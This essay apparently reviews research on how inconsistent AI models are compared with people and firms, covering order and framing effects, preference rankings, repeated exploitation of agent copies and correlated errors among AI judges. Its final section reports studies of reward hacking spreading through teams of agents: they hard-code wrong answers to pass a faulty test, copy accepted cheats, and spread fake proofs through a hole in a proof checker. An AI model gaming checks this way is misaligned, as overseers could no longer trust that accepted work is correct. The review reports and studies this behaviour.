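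The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the chance that a model or person chose a product. In the order columns, a negative number means that a product was more likely to be chosen when it came second.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Nudge | Seen first, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 92.7 |
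| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 0.7 | −42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 37.2 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 13.4 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 7.7 | −4.1 |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first, but it was an extreme case. With ordinary pairs of products, Cherep and colleagues could distinguish an order effect from chance in only 4 of the 17 models. When the two products had equal ratings and prices, they could do so in 13. In the investment choices too, position mattered most when little else separated the options. People might behave similarly, but the human participants saw only the ordinary pairs.

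Cherep and colleagues count all of these effects as biases, but only the order effect is clearly incoherent. A model that buys whichever of two kettles it sees first has no stable preference between them. Relying on ratings can be coherent, though it may be a bad way to shop, since ratings are often a poor guide to quality. Someone who always buys the better-rated product, and the cheaper one when ratings are equal, has a consistent ranking. Llama 4 Maverick came close to following this rule. A lower price raised its chance of choosing a product by 30 points in the ordinary pairs and by 93 points when the ratings were equal.

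Nudges are harder to classify. Eight models responded to them more strongly than people did. But the most effective nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which is information about quality. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a better deal. When the instructions mentioned that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared, so the models could largely ignore them.

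The smaller effects of these factors on people also don't establish that people are more coherent. A person may choose a kettle because she likes its look, regardless of ratings, order or nudges, and the study didn't test whether she would choose it again. The human estimates are imprecise, because only 30 people took part. Of the four kinds of effect that Cherep and colleagues measured in people, only the effect of nudges was statistically significant.

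### Framing effects

Testing models for framing effects is difficult because models have learned from the many textbooks that contain the best-known problems. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) therefore tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on both the disease problem and an invented problem with the same structure. Half of the prompts named the experiment and the other half presented it as a routine task. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the certain option when the description mentioned gains instead of losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, the difference was 50 points.

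| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented problem | 2 | 79 |

Without the name, the model chose the certain option nearly every time under both descriptions, but with the name, its answers differed between the descriptions more than people's do. It seems to have learned how participants in framing experiments are supposed to answer, and to have answered that way when the prompt placed it in one. It can't just have recalled the published percentages, because the effect was larger for the invented problem.

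The result comes from one model and two problems. The model's strong preference for certainty could have hidden a weak framing effect, since it left very few answers that could change. Another of Bose's experiments tested whether models go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. Naming that experiment had a very large effect on gpt-oss-120B but almost none on two Llama models.

Two further tests suggest that gpt-oss-120B makes different kinds of errors from people, not just more or fewer of the same ones. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model showed at most a trace of this tendency. (The prompts stated that stopping would be more cost-effective, which made the error easier to avoid.) Bose also tested anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls someone's estimate towards it. On average, people's estimates move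 about halfway to the number. The model ignored the number when it knew the true quantity. When the quantity was invented, it gave an estimate close to the number, which may be reasonable because it had no other information.

Other models respond to wording even when the prompt doesn't mention an experiment. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a dilemma in which everyone alive has to choose A or B. Those who choose A survive whatever happens, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B. One wording starts with the guarantee that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other includes the fact that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's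 went from choosing it in 25% of trials to only 35%.

This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because B's safety depends on how many other people choose it, and they have presumably read the same wording. If the wording makes B sound attractive, more of them will choose it, which makes it safer. A sensible person could therefore choose A under one wording and B under the other.

### Copying people's biases

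Models may have human biases because they imitate human text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o coin tosses in which it would win $6 or lose some other amount. Normally, it gave losses 1.09 times as much weight as gains, but 1.79 times as much after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people.

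At the lower weight, a model would risk $5 to win $6, because 1.09 × 5 is 5.45, which is less than 6. At the higher weight, it would refuse to risk even $4 to win $6, because 1.79 × 4 is 7.16, which is more than 6. It is odd for a model to adopt loss aversion from an abstract that described it as a bias. But GPT-4o had instructions to answer using only the information in the abstract, so it may have treated the task as predicting what the people in the paper would do.

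In another experiment, the prompt described how people had supposedly bet. GPT-4o's weight on losses was about 1.2 when the people described had avoided losses and 1.07 when they had sought gains. Changing the number of people from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih also told models that two currencies had equal value and that people had chosen 12 units of the first over 11 of the second. That choice shows only that people prefer more money, but the models then favored the first currency.

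These results show that models can pick up a bias by reading about it in a prompt. This makes it more plausible that they also do so in training, which Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't test.

### Choices and prices

None of these experiments had models both choose between bets and price them, so the results can't show whether models have preference reversals, which are among the best-documented inconsistencies in people.

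The closest study is *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which compares models' stated principles with their choices. The researchers asked models for a general view, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then described specific cases. On average, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases. But many of these differences aren't contradictions. In one case, a car could save five pedestrians by hitting two other people, and someone who would sacrifice one life for five might reasonably refuse to sacrifice two. In another, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and the specific question was which of two people the model itself would like.

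Researchers could run a proper test at little expense by repeating Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment on a model, with each question asked in a separate conversation. The bets and the story around them would have to be new, and the prompt shouldn't mention preference reversals, or the model might just copy what it has learned about how people choose.

### One ranking or several

A model that contradicts itself might have several sets of preferences, or one set that its answers reflect unreliably. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to tell which in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. On each of four topics, they had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare 50 items, two at a time. Two topics were factual (which city has more people, which isotope decays more slowly), and the other two were which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should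 hit.

Suppose that a model has a single ranking and that its judgements of all the items are equally noisy. If it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart than either of the other pairs. In general, whenever the first two probabilities are at least one half,

$$P(A\text{ over }C)\ \ge\ \max\{P(A\text{ over }B),\,P(B\text{ over }C)\}$$

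Chawla and colleagues found that models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when the choice was between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman.

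The test doesn't rule out noise that is greater for some items than for others. In Loomes and Pogrebna's example, 100 people waver most in their opinion of the long shot. They choose the money over the safe bet 93% of the time and pick between the two bets at random. Under the rule, they should choose the money over the long shot at least 93% of the time, but they do so only 73% of the time, so the rule would wrongly suggest that they have more than one ranking. This kind of noise can't easily produce a full circle like gpt-oss-20b's, though, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

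Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses a different one from answer to answer, much as the three divisions of a company can each be consistent while their votes go in circles. In their mixture model, the probability of picking item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

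where $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model just picks at random. For most combinations of model and topic, this predicted choices between new pairs of items at least as well as a single ranking did, and the improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and isotopes. The effective number of rankings for the moral dilemmas, which is lower if a model uses some rankings much more than others, was:

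| | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (unreliable fit) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

People are in the middle of the table, but their number means something different. It comes from a survey of many people, so it mostly reflects disagreement among them. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, and another with 26% protected doctors and executives. Each person may have had only one ranking. A model that scores 2.5 therefore disagrees with itself about as much as a crowd of people disagree with each other. (DeepSeek-R1 14B's number is doubtful, because Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five rankings and their method was less accurate with five.)

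A model can also produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in another. The rankings differ because the model has learned conflicting things about Denver, and different ones come up at different times, not because it has three views about what makes a city large.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the mixture. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral wrongs was worse, such as betraying a group or hurting someone. They used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers.

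| What the answers fit | Sets |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Any mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixture that Chawla and colleagues use is a special case of the mixtures in the last row, so it can't exactly fit most of these answers either. This is compatible with their finding that a mixture often predicts better than one ranking, because it can do so even if the models don't work that way.

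Wasson and colleagues also found that swapping which wrong came first changed a model's ranking, or the way its answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when they averaged each model's answers over all sets and orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Averages can therefore make a model look much more coherent than it is in any one conversation, which is also a reason to be cautious about the nearly perfect scores in the investment experiment.

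People and models seem to be inconsistent in different places. In the gambling experiments, people's choices were mostly consistent with each other but conflicted with the prices they put on the gambles. Models have few circular preferences when their choices are averaged over the order of the options, but that order often affects their choices, so a single answer may depend on the order used.

### Unreliable models and outside checks

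Most of the models in these experiments are well behind today's best, and many had to answer without reasoning. Andrews cites work in which later generations of models violated the standards of rational choice less. Of the five models Wasson and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 answered most consistently, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking. Inconsistency may therefore shrink as models improve.

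Even rare mistakes add up, though. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Long tasks are harder still, because one mistake can ruin all the work unless something outside the model catches it.

If a model writes a mathematical proof in the language Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof to know that the steps are correct.

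Suppose that a proof has 10,000 steps and that a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is

$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model can try again, it needs only about 10,010 attempts to finish. The arithmetic resembles that of the watchmaker Hora. Trying again helps only with scattered errors, however, and a model that made the same mistake every time would have to find another route.

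Lean doesn't identify which route is worth trying, and it accepts a correct proof of a useless statement as readily as one of an important statement. People also have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. The model still has to be capable enough to find the right steps, but with a checker it doesn't have to be right every time.

A shopping agent has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can prove that one kettle is the right one to buy. Its user can still check for order effects by having it compare the kettles again in the opposite order. If it picks a different kettle, the order may have determined its choice, and the user still has to decide which one to buy.

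## Where the comparison with people fails

Suppose a shopper and a shopping agent both tend to buy whichever kettle they see first. The shopper may remember a bad purchase for years, and a seller has to find her to profit from her habit. The agent may start its next job with no record of the last one, and a million copies of it may share the habit. But its developer might be able to remove the habit in an afternoon, which nobody can do for the shopper. So even when people and models make the same inconsistent choices, those choices can differ in how much harm they do and how long they persist.

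### Learning from a loss

In the arbitrage experiments, most people stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds of losing money. A deployed language model usually can't learn in the same way, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while it works. It can keep a lesson in its context (the text it can currently read) or in notes it saves. Otherwise, it can't retain the lesson until the developer trains it again.

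Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, tested how well this works over a long period. They had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. The models could buy stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some of these inflated prices, and others delivered too little or sent defective goods. When a model's transcript grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part, but the model could keep up to 20 notes.

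For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The models made 1,141 deals with these suppliers, and 943 of the deals were for an item that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice. At most half of the 943 can have been first purchases, so at least 472 were repeat orders.

The models didn't do much better with honest suppliers. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each repeat order with the lowest price the model had already paid that supplier for that item. A model scores badly if it pays ¥8, then ¥9, then ¥10, and well if it pays those prices in the opposite order. Sixteen of the 18 models scored worse than they would have if they had paid the same prices in random order.

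It isn't clear why. The models may have lost the relevant part of the transcript, and they rarely used their notes (2.1% of actions). The lesson was also hard to learn, because no message named the supplier behind a defective batch. A human merchant might have missed it too, but no people took the test. Fraud alone also didn't ruin any model's results for the year. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers and still made more money than any other model. Claude Opus 4.7 sent them only 0.12%, mainly because it rarely placed an order after contacting one, so it had less need to learn from being cheated.

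Other experiments also found little learning. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, DeepSeek-V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that models' bidding errors were about as large in the last five of 15 auction rounds as in the first five. People may be no different, though. The students in auctions that Loomes and colleagues ran made about as many preference reversals in the sixth round as in the first.

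Models react when someone cheats them openly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents whose partner broke the contract immediately responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. This fits the pattern in people, who drop an inconsistency when they can see how it hurts them. But unlike a person, who still remembers the cheater afterwards, the agent may have no record of him.

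A good system for keeping records can narrow this gap. On *TradeWar* (2026), a test of trade negotiation, an agent that updated its records after every episode scored 68.8, 8 points more than the same agent without these updates. Both versions could remember events within an episode, so the gain came from carrying lessons into the next one.

In practice, it is often the developers who learn from an agent's mistakes. Claudius, a version of Claude, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, where customers talked it into discounts and free items. According to Anthropic, it "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools, made it check prices before quoting them, and added another agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager was added, but refunds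 tripled. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. When Anthropic let journalists try the shop, the journalists found new ways to get free stock. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000.

Without good notes or help from its developer, a model will probably keep an exploitable habit longer than a person would, and lose more to anyone who repeatedly takes advantage of it.

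### One weakness in a million sessions

A trick that works on one shopper may not work on the next, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on all of them, because they have the same weights. This makes it worthwhile to search for very small weaknesses.

Imagine a trick that costs an agent's owner 1 cent per session and earns the exploiter the same amount. Suppose each session costs him 0.2 cents to run, and he needs 10,000 test sessions to find the trick. If he then uses it $N$ times, his profit in dollars is

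$$N\times(0.01-0.002)-10{,}000\times 0.002=0.008N-20$$

After a million sessions, he has made $7,980 and the owner has lost $10,000. He breaks even after 2,500 sessions. The same search would be pointless against one person who falls for the trick three times, since he would spend $20 to make about 2 cents. (It would also be pointless against the agent if a session cost him 2 cents, or if the owner limited how many he could open.)

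*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) includes an experiment on this kind of search. An attacker studied past games against a fixed target and rewrote its strategy after every round. The paper compares eight ways of preparing the target, and the target's results got worse in the early rounds with all eight.

An exploiter can also profit from inconsistency that follows no pattern, as long as he can try again. If an agent refuses an undeserved refund 95% of the time, and each conversation is independent, someone who asks in 20 new conversations has a 64% chance of getting the refund at least once:

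$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

A human clerk would probably recognize him by the third attempt.

However, the owner of many copies can detect a loss of 1 cent per session, while a person who loses a cent on every purchase will probably never find out. Suppose that profit varies from one session to the next with a standard deviation of $1. The average over $N$ sessions then has a standard error of $1/√N. After 100 sessions this is 10 cents, which is too large for anyone to detect the loss. After a million sessions it is 0.1 cents, a tenth of the loss, so an owner who knows what the average profit should be can tell that something is wrong even though no single session looks unusual. The developer can then fix every copy at once.

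A weakness shared by all copies of an agent does much more harm while it lasts, but it may not last as long if someone tracks the combined results across copies.

### Habits with different causes

Human inconsistency comes partly from drives that evolution gave us and partly from limited attention. A hungry person shops differently from one who has just eaten, and no amount of education will stop her from getting hungry again. Models don't get hungry, but they seem to pick up some biases by imitating what people write, and they react to details of the prompt such as the order of the options. (They do have something like limited attention, since only so much text fits in their context.)

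A copied habit should be easier to remove than a drive, because the model doesn't need it for anything. Experiments by Yechiam and Tarabeih with two currencies of equal value provide some evidence for this. When following people's reported preference for one currency didn't reduce the expected winnings, 37.5% of the model runs followed it. When following it halved the expected winnings, only 17% did. In another test, GPT-4o considered a set of bets together instead of one at a time. What it had read about other people's choices then mattered only for the bet with an equal possible gain and loss, where copying them didn't reduce the expected winnings.

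Some of the causes are harder to remove because developers introduce them while training models to be useful. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles. Only versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions had circular preferences. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which made it act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, but they tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, which could make them easy to exploit.

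Customers want helpful agents, so developers will keep making them, and each new model may again tend to give in too easily.

Even when people and models have the same bias on average, they may need different remedies. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people and models make repeated choices and see the results. Both gave too little weight to rare events. But the models relied heavily on the latest outcomes, and they didn't share people's tendency to change their choice after a surprise. A person might therefore learn more than a model from a single shocking loss.

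I expect habits that come from imitation or prompt format to disappear sooner in models than similar habits do in people, provided developers look for them. But by-products of a trait that customers want could last as long as customers want that trait.

### Three pressures toward coherence

Shah points out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an agent can look coherent from the outside and still have a reason to change. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could say the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants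 its owner to have more money and a better gym, it is failing by its own standards.

Grace describes three ways such failures create pressure toward coherence: the agent can reform itself, whatever produced the agent can make it more coherent, or more coherent agents can outcompete it. All three apply to people and models, but at very different speeds.

| Pressure | On people | On models |
|---|---|---|
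| The agent reforms itself | within a few rounds, if it sees the loss | sometimes at once, but the change may disappear when the session ends |
| Its makers reform it | over generations for evolution, or years for parents and teachers | within hours for a small model |
| Competitors win | slowly, since people who waste money rarely disappear | quickly, if customers compare results and switch |

Grace calls these pressures incentives and doesn't claim that they must succeed. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made humans coherent, so the pressure on us can't have been overwhelming. But as she also notes, computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and the effect of an incentive depends on how hard it is to reform. Nobody could adjust a human brain until its choices matched a formula, so human history is poor evidence about how long models will stay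 incoherent.

Competition is the hardest of the three to predict. *Agency and Coherence* argues that a model that trains alone faces only the traps it happens to come across, while coherent rivals would go looking for its weaknesses. One commenter replies that speed can matter more than coherence. Suppose that one agent never makes a mistake, and another makes one on 1% of its steps but works 1% faster. The faster agent gets through 68 steps without a mistake with probability

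$$0.99^{68}\approx 0.505$$

so it wins slightly more than half of all races of that length. In longer races the careful agent has the advantage, and it also gains if it can exploit the other's mistakes. Competition will therefore probably remove incoherence sooner from agents that do long tasks or deal with rivals than from agents that answer short questions.

### Installing a preference

The clearest evidence that makers can reform a model quickly comes from Buchanan and Foster, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude of their choice. They described this attitude by a formula for the value of an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent:

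$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. They trained one version for a $\beta$ of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another for 0.0045. The two values can lead to opposite choices, as in this example:

| | Return | Standard deviation | Value if β = 0.0001 | Value if β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment A | 8% | 10% | 7.98 | 7.26 |
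| Investment B | 12% | 40% | 11.83 | 4.15 |

For each pair of investments, the training pushed the model toward choosing A with odds of

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{\kappa(V_A-V_B)}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how decisive the model should be. With a $\beta$ of 0.0001 and a $\kappa$ of 1, it should prefer B by about 47 to 1.

Buchanan and Foster then tested both versions on pairs that they hadn't used in training, and estimated $\beta$ from the choices as 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on their standard errors, both fall just outside. The misses are too small to matter much. Training took about two and a half hours for the first version and less than an hour for the second.

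This is a small model that answers with a single letter, and Buchanan and Foster could write down exactly what they wanted. Most people couldn't write a formula for how an agent should run their business. But training can also work when the developer can only score results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to bargain as a buyer. If its budget was $B$, the seller's cost was $C$ and they agreed on a price $P$, it received a reward of

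$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

When the buyer's budget was $50 and the seller's cost was $30, a deal at $35 earned the model a reward of 0.75. Any offer above the budget earned −1 and ended the negotiation. Before training, the model usually opened with an offer close to its whole budget. It learned to start low, then for a while conceded so little that many deals failed, and later became better at persuading sellers. The trained model also bargained well against hostile sellers and against stronger sellers than it had met in training.

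### What training leaves alone

Developers can remove an inconsistency this way only if it affects the grade. Buchanan and Foster's model, for example, learned to ignore irrelevant third options only after they graded it on that too. The added grading helped the more cautious version of the model less. Its score on that test rose from 0.59 to 0.80 out of 1, but it also developed circular preferences in 5 of 120 cases, up from almost none.

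The usual methods may also hide some contradictions from developers. Chawla and colleagues point out that the standard way of training models on people's comparisons assumes a single ranking with random noise. A method that treats every contradiction as noise won't reveal that some of them follow a pattern.

This is a good reason to doubt that training will make models coherent in general, but it is a weaker one for inconsistencies that cost money. If developers grade an agent on its profits, it loses points whenever a supplier cheats it, even if nobody thought to test for that weakness. Developers can also search for weaknesses they haven't thought of. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) proposes testing agents against opponents that adapt to them and try to profit from whatever the agents reveal. These opponents often discovered tactics such as probing and deceptive promises without being told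 to use them, and developers can use each successful attack to make the agent harder to exploit.

The inconsistencies most likely to persist are those that harm someone other than the developer. If a shopping agent buys whichever kettle it sees first, sellers will compete for first place and the user will end up with a slightly worse kettle. She probably won't notice, and the developer's grade won't change.

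## Where the comparison with firms fails

A firm can do well even though its members are inconsistent, partly because they catch some of each other's mistakes. Companies now run AI agents in teams that divide up a job and check each other's work. But these agents are often copies of one model, and asking a copy for a second opinion may be little better than asking the same agent twice.

### When a hundred opinions are worth one

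The simplest way for a group to correct its members is to average their answers. Suppose that each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. If a single judge has an error variance of 100, the average has these variances:

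| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 46 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 40.6 | 90.1 |

Typical errors are the square roots of these numbers. A hundred independent judges therefore reduce the typical error by 90%, while a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.9 reduce it by about 5%. Another way to express this is to ask how many independent judges would do equally well:

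$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, so judges with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had copies of 15 fairly small models estimate quantities they couldn't be expected to know exactly, and measured the correlation between the copies' errors. For a typical model, the correlation was 0.91, so 30 copies were worth 1.1 independent judges, and averaging their answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. The copies' average answer to a question was often far from the truth, and every copy shared that error. Only their scatter around the average was independent. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the copies' disagreement but hardly any of the shared error, so their convergence on a number gave little more reason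 to believe it.

On the measure that Hägele and colleagues use, these models are very coherent. A correlation of 0.91 means that scatter, the part of the error that averaging can remove, makes up less than a tenth of the total. Averaging may help more with larger models or other tasks, though perhaps not much more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. Even at 0.53, averaging 30 copies helps less than averaging two independent judges.

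### Different models, similar mistakes

A firm could get its agents from several developers instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help by comparing 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

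Accurate models also agree because they are both right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtracted the agreement one would expect by chance. If each model gives a single answer, their measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so we would expect them to agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond what independent errors would produce, is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with similarly accurate ones from other developers and found that $\kappa$ rose with accuracy.

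The pattern seems to hold for newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with people on the same task.

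| Group | Members | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| People | 10 | 0.08 | 5.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent, equally accurate judges would almost never all be wrong together.

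The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so the data couldn't show mistakes that most of them shared. On two similar tasks, ten people were equivalent to 4.8 and 4.0 independent judges. Forecasts are a fairer test because they can be checked against what happened. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

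Choosing models for their differences can help. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the group was worth 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was more accurate than that of three leading models alone on one set of questions, but slightly less accurate on another (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small models were often wrong. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) replaced at most two of the strongest models in small panels with weaker ones that made different mistakes, which made the panels considerably more diverse and slightly more accurate.

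A group can fail to choose the right answer even when one of its members has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The models' majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors also weaken competition, which in human industries removes some badly run firms. If every firm's agents make the same mistake, no firm loses customers to a rival that avoids it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of job applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but if any were good, no firm would have found out, because none interviewed them.

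### How cheating spreads

So far, the judges have mostly answered separately. Agents in a team also read each other's work, so one agent's bad habit can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests could be passed only with a wrong answer, as if 2 + 2 had to equal 5. The agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed this test, or stop and report the problem. It could also cheat by making the program return 5 for 2 + 2, which the instructions forbade.

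Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' programs that showed which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect remained when Vaid controlled what the record contained. This control matters because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

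Vaid also had another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review the programs. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so a copy can be a good auditor when the rule is clear. But of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway, nearly all after seeing it labeled as rejected. They may have learned from the record how to pass the test by cheating, as well as whether cheating was allowed.

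To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if honest agents had stayed silent, but only 12% if they had posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

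Not every model is this easy to lead astray. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In a Google DeepMind study, 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro split into two camps. One agent found a hole in the program that checked their mathematical proofs, and fake proofs of all the remaining problems spread within 27 minutes, according to the technology news site tbreak. Other agents audited the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints.

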